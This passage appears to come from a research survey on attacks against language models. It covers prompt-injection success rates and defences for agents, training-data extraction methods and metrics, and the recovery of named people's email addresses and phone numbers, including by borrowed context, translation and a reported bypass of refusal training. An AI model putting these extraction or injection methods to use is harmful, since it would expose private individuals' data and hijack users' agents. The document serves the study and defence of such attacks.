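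The ranking of models by vulnerability depends on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's own test, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The order was reversed on the newer Gray Swan benchmark, where the success rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

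### Whether a fixed goal is easier to measure

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that research on attacks has become harder since it moved from classifiers to language models, partly because success is harder to define. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs the chosen label, but people can disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is "harmful". Researchers usually use another language model to judge this, and that model may count a harmless answer as a success or be fooled by the attack itself.

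A bank transfer to one chosen account largely avoids this problem. A program can read the recipient and the amount from the list of transactions, so the result is as definite as a class label. Rando and colleagues accept that prompt injections often have clear goals and that researchers can measure success directly.

Success is again harder to verify if the attacker also needs the user not to notice the action. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check for the harmful action, but in 34 of their 41 scenarios they also had a language model score the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it concealed the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the language model's check in about 53% of those, which gives the reported success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the answer passed only 24% of the time. The reported success rates therefore depend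 heavily on how the language model judged the answer's wording, even though the action itself is easy to verify.

Rando and colleagues' other objections apply even to the plain transfer. An injected text has no perturbation budget and can contain almost anything. Automatic search does not reliably find the best text, and people still write many of the strongest attacks by hand. With a fixed goal, researchers can be sure when an attack has worked, but they cannot conclude from a failed attack that a better one would also fail. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked fairly safe when 11% of attacks succeeded, until somebody wrote attacks specifically for it.

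### Restricting what untrusted text can cause

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, or limit what the agent can do after reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple limit called a *tool filter*. Before the agent opens any outside text, the model picks the tools the user's request needs, and the software withholds the rest. An agent asked to summarise email gets the tool for reading messages but not the one for sending them, so it cannot carry out an injected instruction to forward a message.

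The filter reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on GPT-4o to 7.5%. Under attack, the agent completed 56% of user tasks with the filter, compared with 50% without it. The filter works less well when the agent cannot choose its tools in advance. If a user asks the agent to open a message and do whatever it requests, the filter must either withhold tools that the job may need or allow so many that it gives little protection.

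In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. An agent that pays bills needs the transfer tool, which can also send money to an attacker. The developer could restrict payments to accounts the user has approved, but then the agent could not pay a new supplier whose account number appears only on the bill.

A stricter design separates planning from reading. One model plans the work and never sees the outside text, while isolated models read it and return results in a restricted form. Dziemian and colleagues recommend such designs because some attacks, with only minor changes, worked on many models. The planner still relies on the results, so if a hotel's listing leads an isolated model to rate that hotel best, the planner will recommend it without calling any forbidden tool.

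Detectors have a different drawback because they can stop the agent before it finishes the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one that stops the agent whenever a tool's result looks like an injection. It raised many false alarms, and the agent completed only 21% of user tasks under attack. Stopping the agent can block an attacker who wants it to transfer money, but it helps one who only wants to disrupt the user's work. Anthropic uses detectors that inspect incoming text, and in some products it adds a second program that blocks dangerous actions. In the coding test, the detectors alone reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 13 to 4.

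Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in general but sees clear progress in specific cases. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), commenting on an assistant that had withstood 6,000 injection attempts, still advises against using agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage. If those attempts were independent, they suggest a success rate below about 0.05% for similar attacks, but they are weak evidence of what a more skilled attacker could do.

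## Completing a known passage from the training data

An attacker who wants training data, unlike one who hijacks an agent, can recover only what the model has memorised. The first large demonstration was untargeted, so any memorised passage counted as a success. Researchers later attempted the harder task of recovering particular passages.

### Sampling GPT-2 and keeping what it had memorised

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens each with each of three methods. The first gave the model no prompt, the second did the same but made the opening tokens more random, and the third prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens of text from the web.

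Most of the output was new text, so the researchers tried six scores for picking out the memorised samples. The simplest was perplexity, which is low when the model gives a text's tokens high probabilities on average. Perplexity was a poor guide by itself, because GPT-2 also gives high probabilities to text that keeps repeating one phrase. They got better results by comparing perplexity with a second measure of predictability, such as how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. A sample that GPT-2 predicts easily but the program can hardly shrink is more likely to be memorised.

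Carlini and colleagues took 100 high-scoring samples for each of the 18 combinations of method and score, or 1,800 candidates in total. They searched the web for each one, and OpenAI checked the candidates against the training data. They confirmed 604 distinct memorised examples, about a third of the candidates. The best combination prompted the model with web text and selected samples by the compression score, and 67% of its candidates were memorised. When the samples were generated from an empty prompt and selected by perplexity alone, 9% were memorised.

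Of the 604 examples, 16 contained the contact details of private individuals. The method found whichever examples the model happened to produce and did not target particular people. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that the approach also works on newer systems, extracting training data from the commercial chatbot ChatGPT.

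### Given 50 tokens, find the next 50

Google Research's *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022) set a targeted version of the task, with a final round in January 2023 for the SaTML conference on machine-learning security. Entrants received the first 50 tokens of a training passage (the prefix) and had to produce the exact 50 tokens that follow (the suffix). The model was GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text.

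The organisers preferred a targeted task because recovering information on a chosen subject is a more serious breach than recovering something arbitrary, and because the result is easier to check. To check an untargeted attack on GPT-Neo, they would have had to search more than 800 gigabytes of text for each output, whereas here they only had to compare each answer with the true suffix. A real attacker doesn't have the true suffix and so can't check answers this way.

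Attacks on this task have two steps. The attacker first runs the model many times on the same prefix to generate candidate suffixes. Sampling settings control how often the software picks a less probable token. Too little randomness makes the candidates nearly identical, while too much makes an error in at least one of the 50 tokens likely. The attacker then ranks the candidates and keeps the best. The usual score is likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole suffix after the prefix.

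Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge*, measured how often the model generated the true suffix separately from how often it ranked first. In a trial on 100 prefixes, a single candidate was correct for 28% of them. The true suffix was among 10 candidates for 58% of the prefixes and among 100 candidates for 69%. On a set of 1,000 prefixes, the true suffix was among the 100 candidates for 66.9%, but it was the most probable candidate for only 49.8%. For about 170 of those prefixes, then, the model generated the true suffix but another candidate ranked above it.

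A better ranking method might recover some of these. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) tested 11 methods, most of them from research on membership inference. They used 1,000 of the challenge passages, with 20 candidates for each prefix. Ranking by likelihood recovered 50.8% of the suffixes exactly, and the best alternative recovered 51.0%. On 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%. Two of the methods did clearly worse than likelihood.

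The small gain makes some sense. The same model wrote all the candidates as continuations of the same prefix, so they are all fluent and on the right subject. A memorised suffix stands out mainly because the model gives it an unusually high probability, which likelihood already measures. Generating more than about 20 candidates did not help much either.

### Passages chosen because they could be extracted

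The organisers describe the passages as "somewhat easy-to-extract". They kept a passage only if the model produced its suffix exactly when given a prefix of some length, which could be longer than the 50 tokens that entrants received. The results therefore do not show that GPT-Neo can reproduce half of its training data.

According to *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), the organisers selected passages that the model completed correctly when given the entrants' 50 tokens and the 50 before them. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. (The organisers' own notes mention 100 extra tokens of context instead of 50.) The success rate with the longer prefix is therefore 100% by construction. Al Sahili and colleagues recovered about half of a set of passages that GPT-Neo had certainly memorised, using a shorter prefix. *Ethicist*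 (2023), which presents another attack on the same benchmark, also cautions that success may be higher there than on randomly selected prefixes.

Results on less carefully chosen text are far lower. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public archive of company email in the Pile, also with prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens. With greedy decoding, Pythia 2.8B, another open model trained on the Pile, completed 1.3% of these passages, while Al Sahili and colleagues recovered 56.0% of the challenge passages from the same model.

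Part of that gap comes from the attack, since Al Sahili and colleagues generated 20 candidates and Hayes and colleagues only one. But when Hayes and colleagues calculated the effect of repeated sampling, the share of Enron passages extracted levelled off at 9.04%. Selection probably accounts for most of the remaining difference, although company email isn't typical of the Pile, so 9% may not be the rate for random text either.

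The challenge passages may also occur more than once in the training data. Al Sahili and colleagues say that each occurs only once, but the organisers promise only that each prefix has a single continuation in the Pile. A passage that 50 websites had copied in full would meet that condition, so the success rate of about 50% is weak evidence about text that a model has seen only once.

### Three ways to measure memorisation

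In their work on GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues introduced the term *k-eidetic memorised* for a string that someone can extract from the model and that appears in at most k training examples. Memorisation is more worrying when k is low, as with a random code found on a single page (k = 1), than when k is high, as with a software licence found on thousands of pages. Repeats within a document don't raise k, so one 87-character code that GPT-2 had memorised has k = 1, although it appeared 10 times in the only document that contained it.

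A string counts as extractable if it is the most likely continuation of *some* prefix. The definition does not account for how hard that prefix is to find, which matters a great deal to an attacker with one target.

*Exposure* measures how much the model helps someone guess a secret. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, designed it as a test for developers. The developer makes up a random secret, called a canary, and inserts it in the training data. After training, the developer lists every secret that could have filled the same place and sorts the list by the probability the model gives to each. If R is the set of possible secrets, then

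exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank of the canary)

Suppose the canary is a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is about 13.3, the highest possible value. If it ranks 100th, the exposure is about 6.6, and if it ranks 5,000th, the exposure is 1. Each additional unit of exposure halves the number of guesses needed by an attacker who tries the codes in ranked order.

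*The Secret Sharer* describes inserting a nine-digit number into the training text of a small model. The trained model ranked the number first among a billion possibilities and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. Greedy decoding would still have missed it, because the number began with 2 and the model's most probable first digit was 0. A secret can therefore have the maximum exposure and still be unlikely to appear in normal use.

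They also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in email, which learned from the messages of millions of users. A canary inserted 10,000 times among billions of word sequences reached an exposure of only 10, too low for them to extract it. Researchers still use exposure, as in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), because it can detect slight memorisation even when the model never produces the secret. But it requires a list of possible secrets, which exists for card numbers and door codes but not for the next paragraph of a letter.

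Hayes and colleagues proposed a third measure, *probabilistic extraction*, which suits any text. Let q be the probability that one sample from the model, given the prefix, is exactly the true suffix. As with repeated attacks on an agent, the probability of at least one success in n samples is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.01, then 100 samples give a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker needs 230 samples for a 90% chance and 459 for a 99% chance. The formula overestimated the success of the attacks on agents, but it is accurate here because the software draws each sample independently and q stays the same for a given passage and model. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched.

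Someone who already has the passage can compute q without sampling, by running the model once over the full text and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies this method to books. The method is suited to auditors, because an attacker doesn't have the suffix and has to generate samples.

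The usual greedy test can miss text that is quite easy to extract. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, Pythia 12B had a 16.2% chance of producing the true suffix in one sample, so an attacker would need about six samples on average. Greedy decoding never produced it, because the 37th token of the suffix was the model's second most likely token at that point. The greedy test can also exaggerate the risk from an attacker who makes only a few attempts. Pythia 2.8B completed 1.3% of the Enron passages by greedy decoding, but an attacker who sampled normally needed more than 17 attempts per passage to have at least a 50% chance of extracting each passage in a similar share.

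Real attackers may have other advantages that a test on a single model leaves out. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) points out that attackers can often query several sizes of a model and several versions saved during training.

### Model size, repetition and prefix length

Larger models memorise more. The table gives the share of the 1,000 challenge suffixes that Al Sahili and colleagues recovered from models of different sizes, using 20 candidates ranked by likelihood.

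| Model | Suffixes recovered exactly |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 19.8% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 50.8% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 58.7% |
| GPT-J 6B | 70.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 29.8% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 48.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 56.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 62.5% |

The organisers had selected the passages using GPT-Neo, but Pythia 1.4B did almost as well on them as the GPT-Neo model of similar size. Two models trained on the same text seem to memorise many of the same passages, so whether an attacker can recover a target may depend more on the text than on the model.

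How often a passage is repeated in the training data matters at least as much. Carlini and colleagues found a document in GPT-2's training data that listed web addresses, some of them hundreds of times. They generated 10,000 continuations from the part the addresses had in common. The full-size GPT-2 produced every address that appeared at least 33 times, but none of the three in their paper that appeared 17 times or fewer. A version with 345 million parameters produced about half of the frequent ones, and the smallest version produced none.

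Al Sahili and colleagues controlled repetition directly by fine-tuning two small open models on Enron emails, with some emails in the data once and others up to five times. They then used the text before a phone number as the prefix. Llama-3.2-1B completed 33.5% of the numbers whose email appeared once and 73.6% of those whose email appeared five times. Qwen-2.5-1.5B completed 44.8% and 94.4%. Training made three passes over the data, so even the emails that appeared once were used three times. A phone number is also much shorter than a 50-token suffix, which leaves fewer chances for a wrong token.

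These results suggest that *deduplication*, the removal of repeated text before training, can substantially reduce the extraction of phone numbers but not prevent it. If it had reduced five copies of each email to one, the attack on Qwen might have recovered a little under half of the numbers instead of nearly all of them.

How much deduplication helps also depends on what the developer counts as a copy. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but not repetitions within a document, including the list of web addresses. A phone number repeated in the signatures of 20 different emails would also remain, because the emails differ. Carlini and colleagues recommend finer deduplication but don't expect it to prevent every leak.

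The length and wording of the prefix can determine whether a model reproduces a memorised passage. When Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first few digits of pi, greedy decoding continued correctly for 25 digits. When they put "pi is" before the digits, it continued correctly for 799. They had found 273 of their memorised examples by prompting the model with a few tokens of web text, but the same tokens did not reliably reproduce any of them. The model reproduced nearly all of them with high probability when it was given everything that preceded the memorised text in the sample.

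A targeted attacker thus needs the exact text that comes just before the part they want. Someone with the first page of a contract might have it. Someone who knows only a person's name has to write a prefix and hope it is close enough to the original.

### Recognising the true suffix

Even in the challenge, with passages chosen for being extractable, the top-ranked suffix was wrong about half the time. The organisers therefore asked entrants to list their answers from most to least certain, and stopped the count at the 100th error. Al-Kaswan and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate which answers were right, and scored 40.5% on their own test set of 1,000 prefixes, compared with 30.1% for the organisers' baseline method. But they trained the classifier on 14,000 prefixes with known suffixes, and an attacker rarely has comparable data.

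Al Sahili and colleagues tested scores that need no such training. The most successful score compares the suffix's probability after the true prefix with its probability alone. A stock phrase is fairly likely in either case, while a memorised suffix becomes far more likely after the true prefix. With the threshold set to accept 5% of the wrong suffixes, this score accepted 40.9% of the right ones, compared with 37.2% for likelihood alone.

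This filter works well on the challenge passages. Of 1,000 top-ranked suffixes, about 508 are right and 492 are wrong. The filter would accept roughly 208 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten accepted suffixes would be right.

The same filter would do much worse on ordinary text. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 top-ranked suffixes are right, which is close to the greedy rate for the Enron emails. If the filter's error rates stayed the same, it would accept about 4 right suffixes and 50 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten accepted suffixes would be wrong. Al Sahili and colleagues also expect more false results outside the benchmark, though they do not estimate how many.

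An attacker can try out some kinds of data to see whether they are correct, such as the phone numbers and credit card numbers that Hayes and colleagues mention, but has no similar way to check a sentence from a private letter. When the attacker can check, a list of 100 candidates with one correct entry may be good enough, and ranking hardly matters.

Researchers have had trouble with verification too. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* reports that existing untargeted attacks recovered much more training data than earlier work indicated. One possible explanation it gives is that earlier researchers could not confirm that the models' outputs were training data.

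Confirmed exact matches are good evidence of memorisation. Hayes and colleagues used emails that were not in Pythia 2.8B's training data to test whether the model could produce a 50-token suffix by luck. They calculated that even with 500,000 samples per email, it would have a 90% chance of producing the suffix for only 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages.

Partial matches are more misleading, because some of GPT-2's samples joined memorised fragments from unrelated documents. One sample reproduced a news report of a real murder but named the killer as someone who died in a different attack three years later, an accusation that did not come from the training data.

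## Recovering a named person's contact details

Some attackers who want a person's email address or phone number have the text that came just before it in the training data, such as the body of an email that ends with a signature. Most know only the person's name and perhaps their employer. A model that completes the email correctly may still give a wrong answer when someone asks for the address using the person's name.

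Most of the measurements come from open models released between 2019 and 2022, whose training data researchers can search for the right answers. Developers of many newer open models disclose little about their training data, as Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) point out in *PII-Compass*. We can therefore infer little from these rates about how often a current chatbot would leak contact details.

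### The preceding text, or only a name

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) distinguishes memorising an email address from associating it with its owner. A model has *memorised* an address if some passage from the training data prompts it to output the address. It can *associate* the address with its owner if it also outputs the address when prompted by someone who has never seen the training data, usually with a prompt containing the owner's name. An attacker who knows only a name needs the model to make this association.

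The researchers tested three sizes of GPT-Neo on the Enron emails. They collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses, leaving out Enron's own addresses because those follow a single format that a model could easily imitate. For each pair, the model generated 100 tokens by greedy decoding, and the researchers compared the first email address in the output with the true one. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters.

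| What the prompt contained | Addresses recovered |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens of the original text | 285 (8.80%) |
| 100 tokens of the original text | 246 (7.60%) |
| 50 tokens of the original text | 177 (5.47%) |
| The name, laid out like an email header | 40 (1.24%) |
| The name, in an ordinary sentence | 1 (0.03%) |

The header prompt imitated a layout common in the training data. A shorter piece of the same header contained the same name but recovered no addresses. If the model had been looking up a person, the extra characters should have made little difference. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model was mainly continuing a familiar sequence.

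They judge the risk to any particular person to be low, partly because an attacker who finds the text before an address in public training data can read the address there too, and an outsider doesn't have that text if the data is private. This is a good argument about complete documents, but it fails when the attacker has an incomplete one, such as a court judgment with the names blacked out.

Larger models did somewhat better with names. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on models with up to 20 billion parameters. The largest recovered 109 of 3,294 addresses (3.31%) with the header prompt, and about 1% of phone numbers. It was right more often when a name and an address had appeared together frequently and close to each other. But when the prompt was an ordinary sentence, it recovered only one address, no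 more than GPT-Neo 2.7B had.

In 40 of the 109 cases, the training data contained the header, name and address exactly as the prompt laid them out. Shao and colleagues attribute the other 69, or 2.09% of all the addresses, mostly to association. That reading is more worrying than the earlier one, because the model would have linked a person to an address across different wordings. Some of the 69 could also be lucky guesses.

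### Recovered addresses and guessed ones

GPT-Neo 2.7B gave an email address for each of the 3,238 names in the header test, but 3,198 of the addresses were wrong. An attacker who asked about one person would therefore almost certainly have received a false address.

Even a correct address may not come from the training data. Many employers build every address from the first name and surname, so anyone who knows the format can work out an employee's address. Huang and colleagues wrote a simple rule-based program to do this and compared it with GPT-Neo 2.7B when both were given the part of the address after the @ sign. The program got 15.75% of the addresses right and the model 11.77%. With five example addresses from the same organisation, the program got 46.85% right and the model 37.06%. Only 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers in the second test did not follow a standard format.

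A program with no access to the training data exceeded the 37% success rate, so to measure memorisation, researchers need a control group of people whose details were absent from that data. Huang and colleagues collected an equal number of addresses absent from GPT-Neo's training data and ran the header test on them. The model recovered about six of these (0.19%), compared with 40 (1.24%) of the addresses in its training data, so roughly 34 of the 40 probably depended on training.

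The control also corrects the opposite mistake of dismissing addresses as guesses because they follow a standard format, as 36 of the 40 do. To guess one of these from a name alone, a model must also find the right organisation, which is difficult without having seen the address.

A better-known case had no such control. In December 2023, the *New York Times* reported that researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to obtain work and personal email addresses for more than 30 of the newspaper's employees. About 80% of the work addresses were correct, but many of the personal ones were wrong, some by only a few characters. The researchers had got round OpenAI's training, which the company said teaches its models to reject requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when that information is available online.

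We would expect the gap between the two kinds of address if the model had partly relied on the newspaper's usual format. The near misses among personal addresses suggest memorisation more strongly because no employer sets their format, though people often build those from their names too. Asking the model for the addresses of employees who joined after it was trained would have shown how many it could guess from the format alone.

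### Borrowing another person's context

Phone numbers are harder to guess from a name, so a correct one is better evidence of memorisation. Nakka and colleagues tried to recover them from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that was also trained on the Enron emails. They limited the test to 2,080 people who had a single number in the emails. They assumed the attacker already had the emails of 128 of these people, perhaps from a leak, and tried to recover the numbers of the other 1,952.

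Six prompts containing only the target's name each recovered the numbers of at most three of these people, or about 0.15%. The researchers then had GPT-4 write 128 such prompts, and the best recovered 0.2%. With the text that preceded each number in the training data, a single query recovered up to about 6%. Most of the improvement came from lengthening that text from 10 to 25 tokens, and going beyond 100 tokens added little.

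An attacker who doesn't have the text that preceded the target's phone number in the training data can use the text that preceded a known person's number instead. Nakka and colleagues put such text in front of a question about the target. It contains no information about the target, but it makes the prompt resemble an Enron email. They found that this brought the model's internal representation of the prompt closer to that of the text that actually preceded the target's number.

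The best combination of borrowed text and question recovered 0.92% of the numbers with one query per person. Trying all 128 borrowed texts recovered 3.89% at least once, and 2,308 queries per person recovered 6.86%. With that many queries, an attacker who had only a name and some related emails could do about as well as one who had the true preceding text and used a single query.

These figures overstate what a real attacker could achieve. The 0.92% comes from the best of 128 borrowed texts, which the researchers identified by checking which answers were correct. The 6.86% includes every person for whom at least one of the 2,308 answers was right, so a real attacker would have a list of phone numbers and would still have to rank or dial them.

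Some of the hits could also be luck. If an attacker knows the first six digits of an office's ten-digit numbers, 2,308 different guesses at the last four would include the right one 23% of the time. GPT-J's guesses probably repeated far too often to come near that rate, but only a test on people absent from the emails could measure the effect of luck.

### Filling a blank in a redacted document

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) studies three attacks that assume different amounts of prior knowledge. In *extraction*, the attacker knows nothing about the training data and collects whatever personal details the model produces. In *reconstruction*, the attacker has a training sentence with one detail removed and tries to recover it. In *inference*, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right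 answer. Extraction is untargeted, while the other two attacks aim at one detail in one sentence.

To fill a blank, the attack samples 64 continuations of the text before it and collects the names they contain. It then puts each name c into the sentence and picks

ĉ = argmin_c PPL(s₀ c s₁)

where s₀ and s₁ are the text before and after the blank, and PPL is the perplexity of the completed sentence. For inference, the attack skips the sampling and scores the names on the list.

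The researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails and online reviews of healthcare providers. They left out every detail that GPT-2 could produce before fine-tuning, which removes famous names and easy guesses. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large.

| Fine-tuning data | Extraction (share of details recovered) | Reconstruction of a name | Inference among 100 candidates |
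|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 23.0% | 18.3% | 70.1% |
| Enron emails | 7.2% | 12.7% | 50.5% |
| Healthcare reviews | 13.6% | 1.7% | 28.3% |

A list of candidates helps the attacker a lot. A random choice among 100 candidates would be right 1% of the time, but even with 500 candidates, the attack picked the right name in 51% of court cases. Someone who reads a redacted judgment and knows it concerns one of a few hundred people is in roughly this position.

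Using the text after the blank also helped. An earlier attack that used only the text preceding the blank reconstructed 1.75% of names in the Enron emails, compared with 12.7% for the new one. On the same emails, the new attack ranked the true name first about 70% of the time when that name was among its samples, so its main difficulty was generating the true name.

These attackers have a sentence and try to recover a name blanked out of it, whereas someone who wants a phone number already has the name. The same method applies if the blank hides a number, but long numbers are harder to sample. The fine-tuned models were also trained repeatedly on small, specialised datasets, so their rates do not apply to a detail that appears once in a huge pretraining set.

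Extraction recovered many details, but an attacker could trust few of them. The researchers drew 15,000 samples, or about 4 million tokens, from each model. On the court cases, about 30% of the details that GPT-2 Large produced were real. In the first 500,000 tokens, about half were real, because the details a model produces most readily are more likely to be real.

### The same prompt in another language

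All of these attackers wrote their prompts in English. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether a detail a model memorised from an English page also leaks when the prompt is in another language. Each prompt was the 200 tokens before a detail in the part of the Pile that comes from ordinary web pages. The set contained 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. A language model translated every prompt into French, German, Italian and Spanish.

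They attacked seven models. GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-Neo were trained mostly on English text that certainly included these passages. Two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2.5 models are multilingual, and their developers have not said whether the passages were in the training data. With the original English prompts, the models leaked 3.6% to 15.5% of the email addresses, 3.8% to 11.3% of the handles, and 4.6% to 16.5% of the phone numbers. GPT-J leaked the most of each type.

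The researchers also had language models paraphrase the prompts in English and the other four languages. The table gives the number of correct details for two models, using a range when an entry covers four languages.

| Model and detail | Original English | Translated | Paraphrased in English | Paraphrased in another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, email addresses | 726 | 108–121 | 226 | 7–71 |
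| GPT-J 6B, handles | 1,020 | 337–450 | 284 | 28–168 |
| GPT-J 6B, phone numbers | 495 | 5–21 | 50 | 3–22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, email addresses | 328 | 193–227 | 123 | 13–51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, handles | 591 | 361–479 | 181 | 20–135 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, phone numbers | 285 | 10–61 | 31 | 4–23 |

Translating the prompts reduced leakage much less for Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model, than for GPT-J. Translated prompts extracted 59% to 69% as many email addresses as the English originals from Qwen2.5 7B, but only 15% to 17% as many from GPT-J. A developer who tests a multilingual model only in English may therefore miss some of the leakage.

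Rewording the prompt usually reduced the number of contact details recovered more than translating it did. With Qwen2.5 7B, an English paraphrase reduced the number of email addresses recovered to 123, while a close French translation still recovered 210. With GPT-J, however, the English paraphrase recovered more email addresses and phone numbers than any translation did.

To check whether the models might have seen the translations, Nazare and colleagues searched the web for 200 translated passages per type of detail and found no match. The models could still have guessed, because a translated passage contains the person's name and often the employer's. Translation reduced the recovery of handles and email addresses, which often resemble names, much less than the recovery of phone numbers, as one would expect if some of the answers were guesses.

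But guessing cannot explain most of the English leaks. The researchers instructed the paraphrasing models to keep names, dates and web addresses word for word, so a model that guessed from the name alone should have recovered about as many contact details after paraphrasing. Instead, paraphrasing cut the number of recovered email addresses by about two thirds and phone numbers by about nine tenths.

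Poor paraphrases may explain some of the loss in other languages. The Italian and Spanish versions scored only 41% to 54% on an automatic measure of meaning. But the German ones scored above 90%, and a German paraphrase still cut the number of handles recovered from Qwen2.5 7B from 361 to 43. An attacker who remembers roughly what a web page said would recover far less than these experiments did with the exact text, and one who has only a name would probably recover even less.

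### Redaction and refusal

A developer can remove personal details before training. Lukas and colleagues tested this with a program that recognises names, numbers and other details and replaces each with a blank marker. On the court cases, redaction reduced extraction from 23% to 0%, reconstruction from 18% to 0% and inference from 70% to 1%, the rate expected by chance. GPT-2 Large became slightly worse at predicting new text, with its perplexity rising from 14 to 16.

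The zeros are unreliable because Lukas and colleagues used the same recognition program to redact the training data and to count the leaks. Any name it missed stayed in the data and out of the count. They acknowledge this and conclude that redaction cannot fully prevent leaks. They report that modern programs of this kind find about 97% of names and 80% of care unit numbers in clinical records. In a collection that mentions 100,000 names, a 3% miss rate would leave 3,000 unredacted.

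Training the model with differential privacy instead left more measurable leakage. Inference on the court cases still succeeded 8% of the time, and extraction recovered 3% of the details. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, which protects 20 people who all mention one address in their emails fairly well, but doesn't protect the owner of the address.

Huang and colleagues suggest protecting a trained model with a program that checks its output for sensitive information and then masks it or refuses to answer, but they did not test one. Such a program would have to distinguish private contact details from public ones, since users legitimately ask for the phone numbers of shops and clinics. In its reply to the *New York Times*, OpenAI described a different approach, in which the model itself is trained to refuse. With either approach, the memorised details remain in the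 model's parameters. Someone who gets round the refusal can still extract them, and someone who runs an open model can leave out the checking program.

### Editing and unlearning

*Model editing* directly changes a trained model's parameters to alter particular outputs. Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) used it in *Private Memorization Editing* to replace leaked details with harmless placeholders, such as a generic email address. The developer first attacks the model with 200-token passages from its training data and lists every prompt that produces a real detail.

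For each prompt, the method finds a new final representation x* that would make the model output the placeholder. It then divides the change among the layers of the network. In each layer, a component called the feed-forward block behaves roughly like a memory, turning an internal pattern (a key) into an output (a value). The method estimates each layer's share w of the original output and sets that layer's new value to w·x*. The change to the layer's weight matrix is

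Δ = (V* − V₀*) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K* holds the keys for the leaking prompts, V₀* holds their current values, and V* holds the new ones. K₀ holds keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, which stands in for everything the model should keep doing. The first bracket is the correction the developer wants, and the last bracket keeps the change small for keys that ordinary text also uses.

GPT-J completed 537 Enron email addresses from the preceding 200 tokens before editing, and none of them afterwards. The number of phone numbers it completed from web pages fell from 161 to five. Shorter prompts also recovered almost nothing after editing. Editing out all the leaked email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses together cut leaks in the tests with original text from more than 2,000 to five, and removed all 114 leaks from prompts that used only a name. The model's accuracy on common-sense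 questions did not change, but its predictions on one of the language tests became somewhat worse.

Ruzzetti and colleagues also checked whether removing some details from the model would make it output others. The edited model produced between 54 and 74 new details, depending on prompt length, and none of them was correct.

Another method in their comparison, GRACE, doesn't change the model's parameters but corrects the output when the prompt is a known one. It reduced the 537 leaks to seven. But when the researchers shortened the prompts from 200 tokens to 100, 386 of 476 leaks remained.

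*Unlearning* usually means training a model further so that it stops producing particular data. The version in this comparison, DeMem, rewards the model for answers that differ from the memorised text. It cut the number of addresses GPT-J leaked from 537 to 33, but GPT-Neo 1.3B still leaked 88 of its original 179. DeMem also harmed the models' general abilities more than the editing methods did.

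The near-perfect results for editing come from tests that used greedy decoding and one query per detail. Hayes and colleagues had found that greedy decoding can miss text that a model produces after a few random samples. Ruzzetti and colleagues leave repeated queries to future work, but an attacker seeking one phone number could easily send hundreds of them.

A detail removed in one language may also survive in another. Choi, Min and Choo found that a fact a model had unlearned in English was usually still recoverable in Spanish or Chinese. Nazare and colleagues, who cite this result, found that original and translated prompts had the most similar internal representations in the middle layers of multilingual models. They suspect that existing removal methods leave this shared representation intact, but they have not tested the idea by editing a model and then attacking it in other languages.

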